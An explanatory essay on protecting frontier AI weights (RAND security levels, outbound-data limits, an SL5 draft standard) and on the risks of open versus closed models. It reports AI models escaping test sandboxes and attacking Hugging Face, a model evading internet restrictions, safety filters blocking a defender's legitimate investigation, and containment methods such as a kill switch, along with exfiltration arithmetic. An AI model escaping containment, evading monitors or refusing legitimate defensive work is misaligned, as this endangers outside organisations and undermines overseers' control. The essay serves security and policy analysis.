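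A thief can run stolen weights at once, but would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method. A small terrorist group could do little with a better way to train a frontier model, except perhaps sell it. A rival state or company could use the method for every model it built from then on, and would decide what aims and safeguards those models had.

The exceptions are methods for improving a model after its main training, or for getting more out of it while it runs. These are often cheap enough for a small team to use, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such a team could apply them to models that are already public. A leak of these methods would make open-weight models more dangerous even if no weights left the developer's datacentre.

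## How well can the weights be protected?

A developer can probably keep its weights from hobbyists and most criminals, but nobody has shown that a company can keep them from a leading state that makes stealing them a priority. Stronger protection makes a model harder to study, improve and sell. The usual scale for measuring protection has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND published in 2024 along with its five classes of attacker.

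### The five security levels

RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop, then listed the minimum requirements for a system at that level. Each level also includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic encryption; logins that need more than a password; access only to what each job requires |
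| SL2 | Lone professionals, and untargeted attacks by capable groups | Weights only on servers, never on staff's own devices; monitoring of all copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage; approval by more than one person; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outbound data; encryption while the model runs; four independent layers |
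| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level defined to include protection against insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The definition of SL5 is also less confident than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers specified for its level, whereas an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

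Independent layers of security matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through 25% of attempts, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. But if one administrator can switch off three of the layers, those three aren't independent, because an attacker could get past them all by bribing that administrator.

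RAND did not write the levels as a formal standard, and it warns that a prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular weaknesses. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company could follow nearly every measure for SL4 and still lose its weights because a research team left a copy on an ordinary server and forgot about it.

### How the main protections work

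The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people access them. Some researchers still kept weights on their laptops in May 2025, according to Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025). Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working out how AI companies could reach the top security level.

Most staff don't need access to the weights file itself. A researcher can question a model or start a fine-tuning run through a program that returns only the results and has no command for copying the weights, so very few people need to be able to reach the file. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND thinks that better programs of this kind would ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

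SL3 requires more than one person to approve sensitive steps. If one employee in 100 would help a thief, two approvers chosen independently would both do so in one case in 10,000. The real benefit is smaller, because colleagues who trust each other may approve requests without reading them, and an intruder who controls two people's accounts can use one to approve a request made from the other.

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while a model is running, because an administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, could copy the readable weights from the machine's memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk. The chip uses a secret key built in by its maker to prove to the developer's systems that it is genuine and is running approved software. Those systems release the decryption key for the weights only after this check. The chip then decrypts the weights inside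 a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the most promising next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Gaps remained two years later. The task force's first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the machine's main processor to keep their memory isolated. Chip makers also don't promise protection against physical tampering with the hardware, and current designs don't stop a person from combining several permitted operations to get the weights out. Changing a chip's design takes years, so a company that wants better chips in 2029 has to persuade the makers now.

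Isolation cuts the connections between the weights and the outside world. Software can do this, but because software has flaws, RAND requires hardware instead at critical points from SL4 upwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such flaw, a previously unknown vulnerability through which OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment in July 2026. At SL5 the network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. People still have to bring in software and data, and RAND counts access to air-gapped networks among its attack vectors.

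### What a limit on outbound data can do

A hardware limit on outbound data works even after everything else has failed. A device at the edge of the protected network passes only a fixed amount of data per day, and an intruder who controls all the software inside still can't raise it. The shortest time in which anyone could send out the weights is then

days needed = size of the file ÷ daily limit

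A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than what the site has to send its users. A site that sends 10 billion tokens a day, at four bytes each, sends 40 gigabytes a day. That is about 3.7 megabits a second, slower than many home internet connections. At that limit, stealing a 2-terabyte file would take at least 50 days, even if all the traffic were stolen weights. If the thief had shrunk the file tenfold, it would take 5 days.

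| Tokens sent per day | Limit needed | Time for a 2-terabyte file | Time if shrunk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.4 gigabytes | 5,000 days | 500 days |
| 10 billion | 40 gigabytes | 50 days | 5 days |
| 750 billion | 3 terabytes | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |

The last row is about the size of the service that Brown and colleagues assumed in their study of compression. At that size, a limit on total traffic gives almost no protection. Such a limit works much better for a model that only the company's own staff use.

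These are minimum times because they assume the thief uses all the traffic, which would leave every customer without answers. If the thief could replace only 1% of the traffic without being noticed, the 50 days would become 5,000, or 500 with the smaller file. The limit therefore forces a thief to be either slow or conspicuous, but this helps only if someone is watching the traffic closely enough to notice.

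A company could also spread the service over more sites. If 20 sites each sent 500 million tokens a day, each could have a daily limit of 2 gigabytes. Stealing the full file from one site would then take at least 1,000 days. But a thief inside all 20 could collect 40 gigabytes a day, and every additional site gives attackers another place to break in.

The site could also send out less data. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting it before the answer leaves the protected area. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the 10 billion tokens, the site could cut its limit to 4 gigabytes a day, which would raise the minimum time needed to steal the weights from 50 days to 500.

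RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Going by the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different models, because a limit could protect a model in a research laboratory very well but be nearly useless for a popular chatbot.

### Where the companies stand

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. In her talk of 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. She said this was an informed guess because none of it was publicly stated. The estimate is now 18 months old.

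The companies' own frameworks are hard to compare with RAND's scale. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also need safeguards during development. Neither threshold specifies which attackers the safeguards must stop.

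In May 2025, Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 security standard, from its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for its strongest model. The standard covered roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, such as criminal gangs, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are targets, which a company can publish without having met them.

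Companies have since published more about what they do to protect weights. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the company's conditions for returning to normal work.

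Anthropic went further in November. It set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and postponed training its next model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Other companies may have a similar number of unfixed flaws.

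After its own models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It said its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also reduced standing access and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

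The new measures did not work perfectly in September, when an internal research model got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run should have stopped automatically and did not. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

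OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's more recent arrangements. Frontier training runs without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and OpenAI's strongest models constantly try to find ways out. A central system called Control Room can stop any research job. The software that runs a model must check with Control Room before generating output, and once someone orders a job to stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job. The stop takes at most 35 seconds and doesn't depend on the job's cooperation.

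OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain a misbehaving model, but they overlap with protection against theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists weight security among the company's ways of blocking harmful actions by its own models. Cutting off the internet closes the most convenient way out for both a thief and a model. A fast response also matters in both cases, since an unrestricted 10-gigabit link could carry out a 2-terabyte file five times in two and a half hours, but only about 2% of it in 35 seconds. However, Control Room stops a model's output, and would not by itself stop an employee from copying the weights.

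Anthropic and OpenAI have probably improved on the security that Thiergart described in 2025. Restricted clusters and training without internet access resemble parts of SL4. But a list of measures doesn't show that a system would withstand the attackers in question, and neither company has published evidence of security at SL5.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft standard concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't commit their companies to it.

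The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is an air-gapped network for all the sensitive research. Inside it are "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read the weights:

- Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives that people carry.
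- Connections between buildings in the outer zone pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.
- Nobody may bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones into the secure areas, and critical operations on the weights need two people's authorisation.

Some experiments that AI models design can run in the outer zone, away from the weights. For example, a strong model inside an enclave might write a plan that weaker models outside carry out, so little data has to cross the boundary.

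The design makes it hard to train one model across several datacentres, because the sites constantly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative, having people carry drives between sites once a day, but they accept that such training may be impossible.

They also leave three larger questions open. One is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Another is whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model, since current methods fail against sophisticated attackers. The third is whether even two encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link from a leading state. The draft doesn't yet include measures specifically against a misaligned model inside the network.

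### Can a company keep out a determined state?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. The experts it interviewed disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

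Pessimists can point to breaches at intelligence agencies, which have far more practice than AI developers at guarding secrets. A state can also try many routes over several years, and only one has to work. Developers cannot cut off all access to the weights, because staff have to maintain the machines that use them.

The optimists can answer that weights are harder to steal than most secrets because they are so large. Nobody can memorise 2 terabytes or photograph it like a page. If outbound data is strictly limited, even a successful intruder might need years to copy the weights, which gives the defenders time to notice. This advantage disappears if someone can carry out a drive, so it depends on guards, searches and the honesty of staff. The size of the weights also does not protect the training methods.

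Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Thiergart doesn't believe that any security system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but thinks that strong containment could delay an escape and make attacks much more expensive. Delay may also help a lot against thieves. Open-weight models have been less than a year behind closed ones, so a developer that held off a thief for a year would have protected its model for most of the time that it was better than any model people could download. Even perfect security could keep a capability from thieves only until an equally capable model became public.

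Thiergart argues for protecting a model even after rivals have caught up, because they could still sabotage it. If two countries are close to automating AI research, each has a strong incentive to damage the other's work, and a delay of a few weeks might decide which one leads. The security measures that prevent theft would also prevent sabotage.

Security measures well below SL5 already cause delays and require more computing. OpenAI's tighter rules significantly delayed frontier research, and in August a significant number of its jobs were still waiting for secure systems. Its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Anthropic's postponement was at least six weeks, which Amodei considered substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

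SL5 would affect staff far more. Thiergart says that American government clearances take too long for the industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. She thinks that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to live beside a remote datacentre. She wants the industry to adapt government methods where it can and invent substitutes elsewhere. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which fits RAND's view that companies will probably need help from the security services.

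Even a company that accepted all these burdens might be unable to serve customers. The draft standard allows no part of the SL5 network to be open to the public, and Thiergart lists whether a model could be served at all under SL5 as an unsolved question. The draft is mainly useful to a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, when a model might earn more by doing research inside the company than by serving customers. Until then, a developer will probably sell access to its best models under weaker protection, and a state would find those copies easiest to steal.

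## Can society defend itself once anyone can run the model?

A dangerous model that gets out causes a catastrophe only if a single copy can do enough harm before anyone stops it. How plausible that is depends on the kind of harm. Defenders against hacking can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws. Preparing for an engineered disease may take years, and the lead of closed models over open ones gives defenders only months.

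### What a head start is worth

The main reason for optimism is that closed models usually reach a new ability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace this to the falling cost of training. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and methods let more people reach a given level of ability, but they also let the biggest spenders build more capable models. A dangerous ability should therefore appear first in a few very expensive models and spread later. It would spread even if nobody published or stole any weights, though publication makes this much faster.

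In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between an AI ability first appearing and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use this time to prepare instead of trying to stop the spread for good. Since the cost of reproducing an ability keeps falling, controls on it would have to become more and more invasive. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equally good ones, and planning the recovery from a major attack. For biology, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses. Much of this doesn't involve AI. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and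 offers the lists only as a sketch.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define the general aim of adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given AI ability has spread to a given extent. Özcan and colleagues propose combining open release with spending on public readiness, and warn that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

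Defenders have less time to prepare before open models catch up with closed ones. For most of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind at hacking, but by July 2026 the lag was four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Defenders can't use all of that time. If a developer needs two months to recognise a danger and another month to convince the people who have to act, a five-month lag leaves two months for the work itself. Developers could give defenders more time by reporting what they find in unreleased models.

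### Will small disasters come before large ones?

Scott Alexander's August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten adds a political prediction to the argument from delay. He argues that the public hates paying to prepare for a threat but reacts strongly, even excessively, once it has done damage, citing examples such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid-19. If criminals use open models to hack companies, he expects billions of dollars of damage, then panic and a ban. He thinks governments would act long before hacking made the internet unusable.

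Alexander worries more about biological attacks, but he expects a similar pattern. The median non-state biological attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective, so an early AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one. He predicts that even this would lead governments to ban open models.

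He also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempts while the models are only slightly helpful. Suppose attempts occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and models take *T* years to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by 1,000. The chance of no attempt in that time is

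e^(−*rT*)

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the chance is about 61%. If AI also tripled the number of attempts, the chance would fall to about 22%. These rates are invented, but they show why it matters whether AI makes attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. Alexander thinks it probably will, and he expects hacking to get people's attention in any case.

A bigger problem is that a ban would not recall the model used in the first attack. A small disaster is therefore a useful warning only if the models already in circulation can't cause a large one. If the rise from twofold to a thousandfold is gradual, this is plausible on the day of the attack, but less so if people later find ways to get more out of the same models.

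Alexander would rely on governments to react to hacking and terrorism as they happen, but he makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI. Such a system would try to hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so there might be no minor incident to react to. Preparing for it could also take years of alignment research. He would therefore put political effort into that danger in advance.

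### Opening a model only when the world can withstand it

The forum post *Thoughts on open source AI* turns the argument from delay into the rule that a developer may publish a model's weights once society can withstand whatever the model makes possible. Its author endorsed this rule only about 50%.

It is based on how security researchers handle the flaws they discover. They tell the people affected, allow a reasonable time for repairs, and then publish the details. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic method, it announced the break but gave everyone 90 days to stop using SHA-1 before releasing the remaining details.

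For an AI model, evaluators would first look for serious new harms, using every tool that future users will have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed models. They would report their findings, and the developer would help the people at risk prepare. If the model could write fraudulent emails as well as a human expert, for example, somebody would have to make a reliable detector widely available before the release. Unlike in computer security, there would be no deadline. A model that enabled a catastrophe with no known defence would stay closed.

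People who disagree about the dangers of AI could still agree on this rule. If the dangers are imaginary, the evaluators will find none and the developer can publish. If the dangers are real and nobody can find a defence, the rule becomes a ban. The post described that outcome as a reasonable guess for models a few years away.

One commenter replied that the rule would amount to a ban much sooner, because the list of possible harms is endless, so no model could pass, and only the largest companies could afford the evaluation. The commenter added that the people who would have to strengthen their systems would have little reason to hurry, since they wouldn't benefit from the release. In response, the author proposed applying the rule only to models that took a lot of computing to train, and fining companies that were slow to prepare. The post leaves open who would decide that society was ready,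 which may be the hardest part to settle.

### Abilities that nobody found at release

The author's main doubt was whether evaluators could foresee every harm. A popular open model has far more users than evaluators, and some users will try things the evaluators didn't. The world also changes after release. An open model might be harmless when combined with today's best closed model but dangerous when combined with the next one.

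A model may have abilities that are hard to bring out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) found that the training after the first stage often draws out abilities a model already has instead of adding new ones. The researchers isolated the change this training made inside one model and applied it to another, which then performed better without further training. The method worked best when the second model already had the ability in dormant form. An evaluator who tests a model only as released could easily miss such an ability.

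Another commenter on the post guessed a 1% to 5% chance that a sudden jump of this kind would make a released model dangerous, and suggested accepting the risk. Large improvements look more likely than that, because seven months after Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, researchers found that about 1,000 worked examples could teach it to reason at length. This did not make Llama 3 dangerous, but it shows that defenders should prepare for what a model might do after a year of other people's work on it, as well as for what it can do at release.

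### What computing power limits

Some harms require much more than a copy of the weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that leading states will be able to build or steal frontier models. The difference between those states and weaker groups is then how many chips they have to run the models. If the weights were published, a terrorist group would have the model but would still need a datacentre.

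Computing power does limit large-scale hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), its models used substantial computing power just to find a way onto the internet before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Someone who wanted to attack thousands of organisations at once would need to run many copies of a model, and so would a rogue AI trying to outcompete the systems defending against it. Alexander adds that people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one from it, because that takes the computing power of a frontier laboratory. He would find open weights more frightening if everyone who had them could build a better model.

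Using a model to get one set of instructions for a weapon, and some help with troubleshooting in the laboratory, takes very little computing. In a recent trial in which novices used AI in a biology laboratory for eight weeks, the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, that would cost at most $7. The largest models cost more to run, but even at 100 times that price the bill would be at most $700. The need for chips is therefore hardly any obstacle to harms that require only advice, although it is a real obstacle to harms that require many copies of a model.

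### Who gains more in hacking?

An AI model that finds a software flaw helps whoever acts on the flaw first. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argue that earlier tools for finding flaws helped defenders more than attackers. For years, free tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and more money to spend, and the tools became a standard part of defence.

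During that transition, early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading online shops. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies most at risk. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security tests of such places and rewards for people who report flaws.

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if someone fixes them. AI companies have begun to help, for example through OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, but Kapoor and Narayanan think such efforts are not enough on their own. They accept that restricting access to the strongest models might also help, but not for long, because open models are only months behind.

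A fix also protects only those who install it. The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have warned that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack. Lawfare interprets the warning as an admission that nobody can now keep strong hacking tools from malicious people. A bank that installs updates overnight may end up safer than before, while a hospital that takes months will probably be in more danger.

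Defenders can survive many successful cyberattacks. They can restore data from backups, replace stolen passwords and learn from each attack. Unless an attack disables something like a power grid for a long time, the damage comes from many separate incidents, so stopping 90% of them prevents roughly 90% of the harm.

### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

The best-documented case of an open-weight model helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorting the company's security alerts helped detect the intruder. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

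Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models through the developers' services. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack material, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. Staff used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

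Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its account of the refusals is specific, and it said the episode was no argument against safety measures on closed services.

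The case does show that safeguards can obstruct defenders when they most need help. OpenAI had reduced the usual restrictions on the attacking models, which were closed, for its test, so the defender faced tighter restrictions than the attacker. The case also shows that a defender doesn't always need a model as strong as the attacker's. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of a closed model released in February, while the attacking models included OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol and an even stronger unreleased model. Reading a log is easier than breaking into a company, and Hugging Face had the complete log.

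A closed model might also have done the work if Hugging Face had already joined OpenAI's programme, which gives approved defenders fewer restrictions. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face afterwards and invited others to apply. But Hugging Face would have had to send its sensitive data to an outside service, and such programmes help only organisations that have applied and passed the checks before an attack. An open model is available to organisations outside these programmes, but also to attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks.

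### Why biology is harder to defend

In July 2026, more than a hundred technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. In a statement Anthropic published the same month, Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

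Amodei draws a comparison with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. US regulators authorised the first vaccine about seven months after the programme was announced, which was very fast for a vaccine. But billions of people then needed doses, and the pandemic went on for years. AI might shorten vaccine design, which was already the quickest part, but it would do less to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution. A lag of a few months between closed and open models would not be long enough for these steps unless governments had begun preparing long before.

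Defenders against a pandemic also have to be far more reliable than defenders against hacking. Stopping 90% of attempts would be a great achievement against hackers, but if 100 people tried to start a pandemic, it would leave ten pandemics. Keeping the total risk below 1% would mean holding each person's chance of success to about 0.01%.

So far there is little evidence that AI gives untrained people this ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on the question, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They randomly assigned participants to use either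 the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety filters, so in that respect they resembled open-weight models.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected AI to double it, and so had the experts and professional forecasters they consulted.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
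|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Those results are five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the groups did not differ meaningfully. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells and equipment. More of the AI users kept cells alive and growing (68.8% against 55.3%), though this could just about have been chance. They also got further on average before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

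The trial can't rule out a moderate effect on the core tasks, because so few people in either group completed them. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. A very large effect is much less likely. People who used the models more also showed no sign of doing better, at least on the cell task.

How well the trial's result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. Some lacked manual skill, and a better chatbot may not help much with that. But the models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, which held people back on the second core task. Newer models or specialised biology tools may have corrected this, and anyone can now download a model more capable than those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested novices working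 alone, whereas a group like Aum Shinrikyo would have trained scientists. But the researchers also gave the novices a working laboratory and the right materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Because an attacker needs materials, defenders can act without controlling AI. Many companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. With DNA-synthesis screening, they check who the customer is and whether the order contains sequences from dangerous organisms before they make anything. Toner recommends more of this screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. It would help whether the attacker learned the biology from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

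Screening has gaps, since an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. *Thoughts on open source AI* suggests forcing such companies to screen or closing them down, which would take international agreement. Amodei also fears that a strong enough model would find a way to use materials that nobody checks. For problems of this kind, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that trusted experts use AI to look for gaps, so that governments can close them before attackers find them. Screening could make an attack considerably harder, but it is unlikely to be as reliable as defence against a pandemic weapon would need to be.

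### Could aligned models defend against misaligned ones?

If laboratories learn to align their own models, those models could help contain the misaligned copies other people run. Buck Shlegeris and Daniel Kokotajlo both put some hope in this. The laboratories' models would usually be stronger, and laboratories could run many more copies because they have more chips. Alexander thinks the aligned models would have about six months to warn people and plan before an equally strong open model appeared, and that defenders would still have the advantage after that.

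This assumes that the strongest models are aligned. Alexander himself says that nobody yet knows how to align AI. The attackers in the Hugging Face incident were among the world's most capable models, and the company that owned them was trying to contain them. *Thoughts on open source AI* assumes that a trustworthy closed model watches for attacks throughout the economy, but it also raises the concern that a subtly misaligned one might cooperate with the systems it was meant to stop.

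Pilz and colleagues also point out that many tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model makes little practical difference, and that weaker models eventually reach it. If an open model can already give correct instructions for making a known pathogen, a defender's better model can't stop those instructions from working. It can help detect the outbreak and design a treatment, but people still have to produce and deliver the treatment. Pilz and colleagues therefore name biotechnology as a field where even superior models might not be enough.

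A strong model also can't protect organisations such as hospitals and water companies until they install it, give it access to their systems and act on what it finds. To shut down a dangerous copy on somebody else's computer, defenders would need to know it was there and have the legal power to act. Toner is less confident about defence against AI systems with aims of their own than about defence against human misuse. Societies have often adapted to dangerous new tools, but they have never had to deal with machines more capable than people.

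Aligned defenders would probably be most useful against a rogue system that has to acquire computing power, copy itself and break into other systems, because each step gives them something to detect. A few people who run a downloaded model on an offline computer and ask it for advice would give the defenders almost nothing to detect until they ordered materials or released what they had made.

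## What are the dangers of keeping weights closed?

Keeping a model's weights closed limits who can misuse it, but everyone else has to trust the company or government that holds them. The holder might abuse the model, lose control of it without telling anyone, or cut off people who depend on it. Much of the case for open weights is based on these dangers.

### The industry letter

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic never signed.

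The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. A business, university or hospital can build on a published model without training its own or paying a frontier developer for every task, and can keep its data on its own computers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes projects that no large company would have found profitable. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava diseases where there is no signal. Nobody considers models like these dangerous, so they are a stronger argument against a general ban on open weights than for publishing frontier models.

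The signatories argue that closed models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. When an economy relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. If the weights are open, many independent teams can look for flaws and develop safeguards.

There is good evidence that closed models can fail without the public knowing. During a hacking test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta had offered the model to the public since 9 July 2026 but did not disclose the breach until 5 August, according to Tech Policy Press. However, outsiders could have learned about the breach without the weights if Meta had reported it sooner, and a government could require such reporting without making anyone publish a model.

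Dependence on a few providers is harder to fix this way. Three companies account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through developers' paid interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for one of the letter's signatories. A closed model can also suddenly become unavailable, unlike a downloaded one. This happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an export-control order in June 2026, which Tech Brew called abrupt.

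The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for harms that start small, such as most fraud and hacking, but a model's ability to help cause a pandemic might not be demonstrated until one has happened.

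### Who could misuse a closed model?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed account of how a few people could misuse a closed model. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove the need for that cooperation. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are the heads of leading AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

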